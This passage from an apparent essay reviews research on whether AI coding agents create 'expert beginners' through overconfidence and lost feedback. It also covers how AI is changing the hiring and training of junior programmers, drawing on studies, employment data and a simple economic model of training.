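Dietrich's bowler improved quickly for a few months before levelling off, but a beginner with an agent can produce working software without improving at all. Andrew Stellman, who adapted a C# textbook to include AI exercises, calls the problem a "cognitive shortcut paradox" in his writing for the publisher O'Reilly. People need coding experience to judge what AI writes, but relying on AI too early can keep them from getting that experience. A learner who pastes an exercise into an assistant gets a working program within seconds, which feels like progress. Their lack of skill may not show until months later, when they have to debug a complex system.

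Stellman reports impressions, but the experiments on learning also found losses among people who delegated. Yao cites a 2022 study that comes closer to showing a plateau. In that study, recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it, became less engaged and stopped improving.

AI can also help people who have stopped improving by showing them a method they have never seen. Suppose the online shop's programmer still tests every change by placing an order by hand. If an agent writes automated tests for its own changes, the programmer could discover a better method in an afternoon without a colleague suggesting it. Two examples in Yao's review suggest that this works best when people keep doing the work themselves. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, with most of the gains among weaker players. In advertising, non-experts wrote better copy when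 a language model commented on their drafts, while experts' copy got worse when the model wrote the draft.

According to jedi.be's *Learning Rate Beats Years of Experience*, senior developers worry that juniors won't learn what good work looks like, while juniors say they are learning much faster with AI. Both groups could be right, since they may be thinking of different juniors.

### Misplaced confidence

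In most experiments on confidence, researchers ask people about one piece of work, such as whether their code is secure. An expert beginner's false belief is about their general ability. The experiments can therefore suggest how such a belief might start, but they don't measure how many programmers hold it.

*The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning. The researchers watched 21 students on an introductory course write a short C++ program that reads a list of numbers and reports whether more are positive or negative. The students could use Copilot and ChatGPT, and all but one finished within the 35 minutes allowed, but about half struggled along the way. One copied a program from ChatGPT and then asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" The student got more help from ChatGPT, and the program passed every test.

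Prather and colleagues concluded that the students who struggled overestimated how well they had done and finished with an "illusion of competence". But everyone in the study had AI, and an earlier study of the same exercise without it had found many of the same difficulties. The researchers also inferred the illusion from what students said and did, without comparing self-ratings with test scores. One student said "I am a failure" halfway through, but after passing the tests said ChatGPT had helped to validate their own solution, which suggests that the confidence appears late in the exercise.

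*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. Its 47 participants, mostly students, worked on five security-related tasks, and 33 of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's early Codex model. On four of the tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often. When they had to add a student's name to a database, for example, 36% left the code open to an attacker who types database commands in place of a name, compared with 7% of those without the assistant. Across all the tasks, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Yet on every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answer was secure.

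Current models write much better code than Codex did, so the rate of insecure answers is out of date. It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant produced a fully secure solution to either of two tasks, with or without Copilot, but most believed they had. On one task, only three people without Copilot and one with it said their solution was insecure, and Copilot had no significant effect on these self-assessments.

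Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested more directly whether people check what AI tells them. In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles whose obvious answers were wrong. About two-thirds of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others. People consulted it about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

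| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 46% |
| Assistant available and right | 71% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 32% |

The 80% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. Even without the assistant, more than half the answers were wrong. Judging by the figures in the table, the assistant improved people's results as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. It was right about half the time, so people who had it should have scored around 51%, some five points more than the others. Their confidence was almost 12 points higher, at 77% instead of 65%, so the improvement justified only part of the extra confidence. Confidence also didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

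AI seems to make strong performers overconfident as well as weak ones. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people who used ChatGPT for logical reasoning overestimated their results by a similar amount at every level of performance. The experienced developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Overconfidence may still do expert beginners more harm, because they have more left to learn.

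### Judging the code and judging oneself

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), the study closest to the question of expert beginners, found that programmers judge themselves fairly well. In the study, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

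| Program | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 89% | 33 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 67% | 87 seconds |

Before they knew about this test, participants had rated how well they understood their own two programs on a five-point scale. Those who gave a rating one point higher needed about 20% less time per error. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 12 said they understood the handwritten program better, three said the reverse, and 18 saw no difference. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, too, students with higher scores rated their own understanding higher, and those who had used the agent generally rated theirs lower.

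These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because people tend to be too confident about whether a result is right but have a reasonable idea of how well they understand it. One of Oertel's participants described checking an AI-written program as "tests pass, zap, done", and called it a problem for their future self. That programmer knew they had checked too little, so they didn't have the expert beginner's false belief.

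A programmer could still become an expert beginner by deciding that understanding their code no longer matters. They may admit they can't explain it but think expertise now means getting agents to produce working software. That belief isn't obviously false, since someone who understands the company's business and checks the results well may be very good at the job. But it is false if the programmer can't tell a sound design from one that merely passes its tests.

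### Feedback that never reaches the programmer

Programmers who write their own code learn a lot from their mistakes, but an agent now makes and fixes many of those mistakes without the programmer seeing them. An agent can also hide the consequences of poor design. Suppose a junior programmer accepts a design in which the shop and the warehouse keep separate copies of each address. Two years later, parcels start going astray, and the programmer asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent adds a nightly job that compares the two copies. The parcels now arrive, but the programmer never learns that the design caused the problem.

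Code review by colleagues may not correct this either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved far more changes without comment as the amount of AI-written code increased. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that they thought about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it when they used AI assistants. Engineers therefore rely more on review, even though reviewers have less time for each change.

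Even so, few programmers can use AI for long without noticing faults in the code it writes. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and all but one reported accepting AI-written code that they later found had a subtle bug. About 93% said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain. Developers who say this are at least partly aware of the gap in their knowledge.

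AI can also supply feedback that programmers lacked. Dietrich's "tech guy", the only programmer at a small firm, had no colleague able to judge his code. An agent can now point out within a minute that the program stores passwords unsafely. A senior developer who never learned how databases handle two changes at once may be too ashamed to ask a junior, but can ask an agent privately. This benefit is plausible but unproven, and it does little for expert beginners, who don't think they have anything to ask. An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request avoids that problem, as long as the author can't dismiss its comments.

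### Three programmers

Agents came into wide use only in 2025, so no junior has yet spent five years shipping agent-written code. Whether such a junior's skill stalls will depend on whether they work out why the code was written as it was or only watch the tests pass. Five years of merged changes, and perhaps a promotion, could easily convince them that they are an expert. Without AI, their failures would have challenged that belief much earlier. With it, the belief may go unchallenged until an agent can't solve a problem and a colleague asks them to take over, which may never happen if agents become good enough.

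A veteran who has built routine features for twelve years fits Dietrich's description better. Their skill stalled before AI arrived. They have a senior title and their features have always worked, so they may well think they are an expert. Their main advantage was speed at routine coding, which an agent now gives to everyone. Losing that advantage could show them how much they haven't learned. Or they might use the agent to produce three times as many features with the same weaknesses, and take the increase as further proof of expertise.

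The third programmer is a Java expert who has just started using Rust. Their skill isn't stalled, and they know they are new to the language. The danger is that they will trust the tool too much. One of Perry's participants, who was weak in JavaScript, said "I trusted the machine to know more than I did". Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes and explains them in detail, but an agent may fix them before the programmer reads the explanation. In three years, colleagues may treat the programmer as a Rust expert because of their reputation in Java. If the programmer comes to agree without having learned much Rust, they will be an expert beginner in that language.

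| Programmer | Stalled skill? | False belief? | No corrective feedback? | How AI changes their position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, five years with agents | If they delegated without studying the code | Possibly | Likely while agents can fix the problems | May hide the stall |
| Veteran of routine features | Yes, before AI | Likely | Yes | Removes the advantage of speed, but may reveal the stall |
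| Java expert new to Rust | Not yet | Not at first | Depends on whether they read the errors | Speeds up the start, but may slow learning |

The veteran's case suggests that AI could widen the gap between experts and expert beginners of equal seniority. Suppose two equally large groups of senior developers produce the same amount of useful work. With an agent, the experts produce 40% more and the expert beginners 10% more, so the experts are now 27% ahead. The average gain among seniors is 25%. If juniors also gain 25%, a study that compares job levels would find no difference between juniors and seniors in how much they gain, and would miss the new gap among seniors.

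Some evidence suggests that people with similar experience use AI differently. In Latif's survey, half of the developers with eight to fifteen years' experience said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, compared with only about one in ten of those with less experience. Developers who read more carefully also reported fewer bugs in code they had accepted, although all these findings are self-reported. When Latif and colleagues asked 14 developers to explain or change an application they had just built, the fastest were those who had written or deliberately read the code themselves, or had made the agent follow their team's conventions, rather than those with the most experience or the highest titles.

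Oertel and colleagues also found that each extra year of professional experience went with about 5% more time per planted error. Among people with equal experience, each extra point of self-rated programming proficiency went with 37% less time. If the sample had contained many expert beginners, self-ratings should have predicted these times much less well. But the researchers didn't report whether proficiency mattered more for AI-written code than for handwritten code, so the result doesn't show that AI widens the gap.

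### How to find an expert beginner

None of these studies measures expert beginners directly. They measure understanding, confidence or checking, usually in a single session, but an expert beginner is someone whose skill stays flat for years and who keeps falsely believing they are an expert despite feedback.

A study could measure expert beginners by testing several hundred programmers once a year for at least three years. Each time, the participants would find faults in an unfamiliar design and repair an old program, first without AI and then with an agent. Before seeing their results, they would estimate their score and their rank among the other participants. This would measure calibration, which *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* defines as how closely people's judgement of their performance matches their actual performance. The researchers would then show everyone their results,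 along with a better solution, and ask for a new estimate. They would count as expert beginners only those who scored low, didn't improve during the study and still overrated themselves after seeing their results.

Researchers could test whether AI produces expert beginners by randomly giving some participants an ordinary agent and others one that asks them to attempt or explain the work first. Comparing developers who use agents with developers who use no AI would be harder, because many now refuse to work without it. If 5% of one group and 10% of the other became expert beginners, the study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The need for so many participants may be one reason nobody seems to have run such a study.

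### Remedies

Human review is the most familiar remedy, but reviewers are poor at spotting some AI mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Participants recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve, and were equally confident about both. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. One developer in Latif's study said that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me" after merging a faulty change on the strength of an AI's tidy summary.

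Code review can still reveal what the author doesn't know, even if it misses bugs. Another developer in Latif's study recalled submitting AI-written code in their first month at work and being unable to tell the reviewer why it was structured that way. They went back and learned it. This worked because the reviewer asked a question instead of just approving the change, and a newcomer could hardly ignore the question. A lead developer who reviews everyone else's code may never face such a question.

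Explaining code helps most when something checks the explanation. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), participants described who could see what in the software they had built. One wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", but the program let anyone open a PDF. Such mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia than with a Claude-based assistant. Aporia keeps the programmer's design decisions in a list they can return to. Participants made about as many claims with either tool, so saying less doesn't explain the improvement. At the shop, a reviewer could ask the author what happens to an address after the labels have printed, then run that case.

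Giving people feedback on how they use AI may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer, and raised their odds of answering correctly in a later test without AI by about half. Awarding people points for doing the work themselves had no detectable effect on either outcome.

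Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more wrong advice when they earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42% of it, up from 20%, but still followed more than half. Programmers can get feedback this quickly from a test, but not on a design.

Regular work without AI has the least direct evidence behind it. Yao argues that tests which prohibit AI can reveal differences in skill that AI-assisted work hides, and cites an MIT committee's suggestion that students could use AI freely on assignments if the course's main assessment bans it. Nobody knows whether an AI-free day each month would keep working programmers from stalling, but it would at least give them a result they couldn't credit to the agent. An expert beginner could dismiss a poor result by saying that nobody works without AI any more. That excuse would be less convincing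 if the exercise were to fix a real bug that the firm's agents had already failed to fix.

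## Whether employers still hire and train junior programmers

Most programmers learned their trade by doing routine paid work. A junior programmer at the online shop might spend a year making small fixes while a senior programmer answers questions and corrects mistakes. The work is useful to the shop and teaches the junior how a real system fails. If an AI agent can make the same fixes in minutes, the shop has less reason to have a senior programmer train a junior.

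### How juniors pay for their training

Most programming skills are useful to many employers. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach such skills, because a rival can hire the worker once the training is over. Juniors could pay for the training themselves, but *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a model of how skills pass from experts to novices, assumes that novices have no savings and can't borrow, so they can only offer their labour in return. Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management described the employer's side of this bargain to Kellogg Insight (2026) as "I'm going to pay you less than how much you produce".

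According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, and so recover the cost of training before the associate can leave. Software firms have recovered training costs in much the same way through the routine code that junior programmers write, though they don't bill for it directly.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) asked how training changes when AI does the menial work. Their answer depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio. In one version of the paper, this is the value of what a trained worker produces with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. In another, it is a trained worker's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as before AI. Below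 that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trained programmer produces *K* a year, a junior with skill *x* produces *x*, and people discount future income at a yearly rate *r*. The firm keeps everything the junior produces and teaches gradually, because a junior who had learned everything would leave. If training lasts *T* years, the most skill the firm can let the junior have at time *t* is

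x(t) = Ke^(−r(T − t))

A junior who starts with skill *Ke*^(−*rT*) gains equally from leaving now and from waiting to earn the full *K*. The junior's output over the whole period *T* is worth *KTe*^(−*rT*) to the firm, which is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. The starting skill is then *K*/*e*, about 37% of *K*, and the firm has to teach that much before it gets anything back.

Now suppose AI can do, almost for free, anything a programmer of skill *A* can do. A junior below that level earns the firm nothing. If *A* is less than K/e, the bargain doesn't change, because the junior starts above *A*. If *A* is higher, the firm has to teach more at the start, which leaves it less knowledge to exchange for the junior's labour. In the table, *K* is 100, *r* is 25%, and teaching takes up 100 worth of senior programmers' time.

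| What AI produces alone | Ratio of K to A | Years of training after the start | Value of junior's output | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 147 | 47 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 123 | 23 |
| 75 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 86 | −14 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 38 | −62 |

With these numbers, the firm stops training when AI reaches about 70, although a trained programmer would still produce over 40% more than AI alone. The firm would stop sooner if it had to pay the junior a salary, as real firms do.

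### Juniors who earn their keep sooner

AI may also make trained programmers more productive, as the argument about complements predicts. If *K* doubles to 200 while AI alone produces 60, the ratio is 3.3, and the junior's output during training is worth 294, twice as much as before. Kellogg Insight notes that AI "raises the ceiling" on what trainees can do.

Juniors may also become useful sooner, as newcomers did in the customer-support study. A junior who can make useful changes in the first week costs less to train, so the firm loses less if they leave.

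Hiring a junior programmer who uses an AI agent makes sense only if the junior adds something to what the agent produces. If a senior programmer could get the same change by prompting the agent, the junior's impressive first week is worth little to the employer. A junior who delegates everything to the agent may also learn too little to be worth keeping.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes a "frontier apprenticeship", in which juniors work without AI on some of the tasks it can't yet handle. The firm accepts lower quality for a while in return for a more skilled programmer later. The paper suggests that firms may avoid some of this loss of quality if juniors practise with a restricted assistant and use the full tool for work they deliver. The high-school mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of solutions worked in a similar way, but nobody has tested the idea on work where feedback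 is slow and unclear.

Colleges may provide some of the training in place of employers. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that Georgia Tech researched what AT&T wanted and trained students for a month before their internships there. A Tulane professor told Hollingsworth and Forster that companies now want graduates who can go straight into something like middle management.

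### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its data to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

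Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

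Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI became less likely to leave, and the drop was at least as large as among young workers in the least exposed jobs. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and stayed flat or rose where they mainly use it to help them work. Base pay changed little, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a good deal in software.

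Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these facts don't show how much of the decline AI caused. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points at ADP's firms, but only about 2 points in a large national government survey, where it could be due to chance. Large firms make up a bigger share of ADP's sample than of the economy as a whole.

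### Firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so some economists compare firms instead. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, updated May 2026) uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was under 4% of the firms but about 16% of employment.

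Junior employment followed the same trend at the adopters and the other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes shocks that affect the whole firm equally, gave a similar result. Slower hiring again explained most of the decline.

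Under their explanation, AI could bring juniors' output closer to seniors' while widening the gap in employment between them. Suppose the shop has 30 routine tickets a month and three juniors who each complete 10. An agent takes over 10 tickets and doubles the juniors' speed on the rest. The shop now needs only one junior for the remaining 20, even though AI has raised juniors' productivity more than anyone else's. It would keep the other two only if it wanted more software or could give them some of the senior's work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that senior tasks were moving to juniors.

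The decline in junior hiring began when chat tools could do far less than today's agents. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do soon. If those firms expected too much, junior hiring could recover.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found, by contrast, that using AI chatbots made no detectable difference to Danish workers' earnings or hours. Its estimates rule out average effects above 2%. The study linked survey answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Its latest survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development.

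Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is a serious objection to blaming AI for the fall, since an employer's own use of AI should affect its hiring. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports a similar conclusion about 22- to 25-year-olds in Norway, where 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe.

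The American and Danish results can both be right. A firm that hires someone to build AI into its work has probably changed more than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. If firms everywhere slowed hiring because they expected AI to improve, comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't would also miss part of the effect. The Danish records end before coding agents became common, so they can't show how agents have affected hiring.

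### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Any of three changes could have reduced hiring without AI. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. From 2022, a change in tax law stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

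A general slowdown would hit young people hardest even if no employer meant it to, because more of them still need a firm to hire them, while older workers mostly need only to keep the jobs they have. So a tax rule could produce an age gap in employment even if it applied equally to senior salaries.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. They used firms with records going back to 2018 and compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

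| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The last estimate isn't statistically significant. Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect along with the effects of other causes, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. But the adjustment may instead reveal a problem for graduates that has little to do with AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The role of remote work is also disputed. Another study, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more of the pattern.

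Interest rates look like a poor explanation for the gap, since it kept growing after rates stabilised and then fell. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. The end of the pandemic boom explains only part of the decline, because exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, lost that advantage by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points behind the others.

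To test whether over-hiring and the tax change explained the pattern, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, and separately removed technology firms. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that trouble in the technology industry doesn't explain the pattern across the whole economy. But the test provides little evidence about programmers, because it leaves them out. Junior programmers could have suffered from the end of the boom, the tax rule and AI at once, even if only AI hurt young people in other occupations exposed to it.

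### Junior developers in late 2026

By autumn 2026, demand for programmers was recovering, but young programmers were still struggling. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that American software job listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment had fallen 20%. The article concluded that AI is "locking out everyone except the experts", but those figures show only that young people are doing badly, and a thirty-year-old of ordinary ability may be finding work quite easily.

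Hollingsworth and Forster report an Associated Press analysis that put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%. The number of these graduates had tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, so they would have had a harder time finding work even if firms had hired as many juniors as before.

Junior developers' pay has not fallen along with hiring. In ADP's data, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT came out, though the difference had shrunk by 2026. Firms may have stopped hiring the juniors they would have paid least, which would raise average pay even if no one's salary went up.

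Anthropic is an extreme example. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that juniors made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as its use of agents grew. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, according to the full report as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

These figures are shares, and the company tripled in size. If technical hiring also tripled, the number of juniors hired would have stayed the same, for example 27 out of 300 instead of 27 out of 100. If the technical staff tripled, the number of juniors on it would have doubled. At a firm that wasn't growing, the same change in shares would have meant far fewer juniors.

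Some direct evidence suggests that AI was a reason. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the report, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said in an April survey that AI had reduced their hiring. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". But Anthropic sells the agents, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays criticism of the company's motives from outside researchers quoted in the Guardian. An AI company also needs skills that few other employers need.

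Hiring forecasts also vary. The Global Recruiter's *Tech “Job-pocalypse” Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026) reports that 48% of British firms plan to increase software hiring. The figure comes from CodeYourFuture, a charity that trains programmers, and the increase may not include juniors.

Commentators often infer from the timing that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, writes that junior hiring collapsed from about 2023, which was "probably not coincidentally" when AI-assisted coding took off. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom fit that date just as well. Seldo also suggests that firms hire fewer juniors because coding interviews no longer help identify good ones, which makes each hire riskier. If so, better interviews could bring back some of the jobs without any change in AI.

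### Fewer computing students

Students are now turning away from computing. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, compares American enrolment with the previous autumn:

| Programme | Change in enrolment |
|---|---|
| Computing, four-year colleges | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year colleges | −12.3% |
| Computing, graduate | −10.4% |
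| Health, four-year colleges | +6.2% |
| All students | +0.2% |

The figures are preliminary, and the Clearinghouse gives no reason for the fall in computing. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI, along with costs and limits on federal loans for graduate students. Many graduate computing students come from abroad, and Hollingsworth and Forster report that changes in immigration policy have made it harder for them to find work. Fear of AI is therefore a more convincing explanation for the fall among undergraduates than among graduate students.

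The drop in enrollment should eventually make it easier for graduates to find jobs. But most students who started four-year degrees in 2026 will graduate in 2030, so it does little to help people looking for work now.

### Jobs and skill are different things

A widening gap in employment between junior and senior programmers doesn't prove that the gap in skill is widening. If a company replaces two of its three juniors with an AI agent, all three are still as skilled as they were the day before. Companies may also have become choosier. If they used to hire the best 60 of every 100 applicants and now hire the best 40, the average employed junior will be more skilled than before, and closer in skill to the seniors.

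The skill gap could still widen later, because the people who weren't hired don't get to practise on real systems. The job gap would then have caused the skill gap, rather than the reverse, and a study of only employed programmers would not show it.

Firms that hire only experienced programmers may still not get experts. After the first few years, experience is a poor guide to skill, so a firm that requires ten years of it can still hire an expert beginner. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement instead of technical knowledge and implementation. That should help if the managers can recognise judgement in an interview, but they can mistake an expert beginner's confidence for it.

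### Where the next experts would come from

Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, told the Associated Press that if firms don't change how they hire, "they're not going to have mid-level career people in a few years". A shortage of experts would take longer to appear. Suppose an industry hires 100 juniors a year, everyone stays for 35 years, and people become experts after ten. Suppose hiring then falls by 20% for five years and recovers.

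| | Normal number | Lowest number | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers with 3–8 years' experience | 500 | 400 | Year 8 |
| Experts | 2,500 | 2,400 | Year 15 |

The industry loses a fifth of its mid-level programmers but only 4% of its experts, because most experts started long before the fall. If hiring never recovered, the number of experts would also fall by 20%, but this would take 35 years. A short slump in junior hiring therefore mainly hurts juniors and firms that need mid-level staff.

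Each firm has a reason to let the slump in junior hiring continue, because it saves money by not training anyone and can hope to hire a mid-level programmer from a rival later. If its rivals all do the same, mid-level programmers will become scarcer and more expensive. Higher pay would make training more attractive to juniors, but they would still have to find an employer willing to train them.

None of this matters much if agents come to do what experts do now. A junior hired in 2026 might become an expert in about 2036, and METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, experts already had only a modest advantage over intermediate users. If agents keep improving at this rate, firms that stop training programmers will have avoided preparing people for work that no longer exists. Persuading those firms to train more would then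 waste money and, worse, several years of the trainees' lives.

But firms cutting back on training doesn't show that experts will soon be unnecessary. In the simplified model, the firm stopped training while a trained programmer could still produce over 40% more than AI alone, because much of the benefit went to the programmer and to later employers. Training too few programmers also takes longer to correct than training too many. A firm can stop training next year, but if it finds in 2036 that it still needs experts, it will have to wait years for new ones unless it can hire people trained elsewhere.
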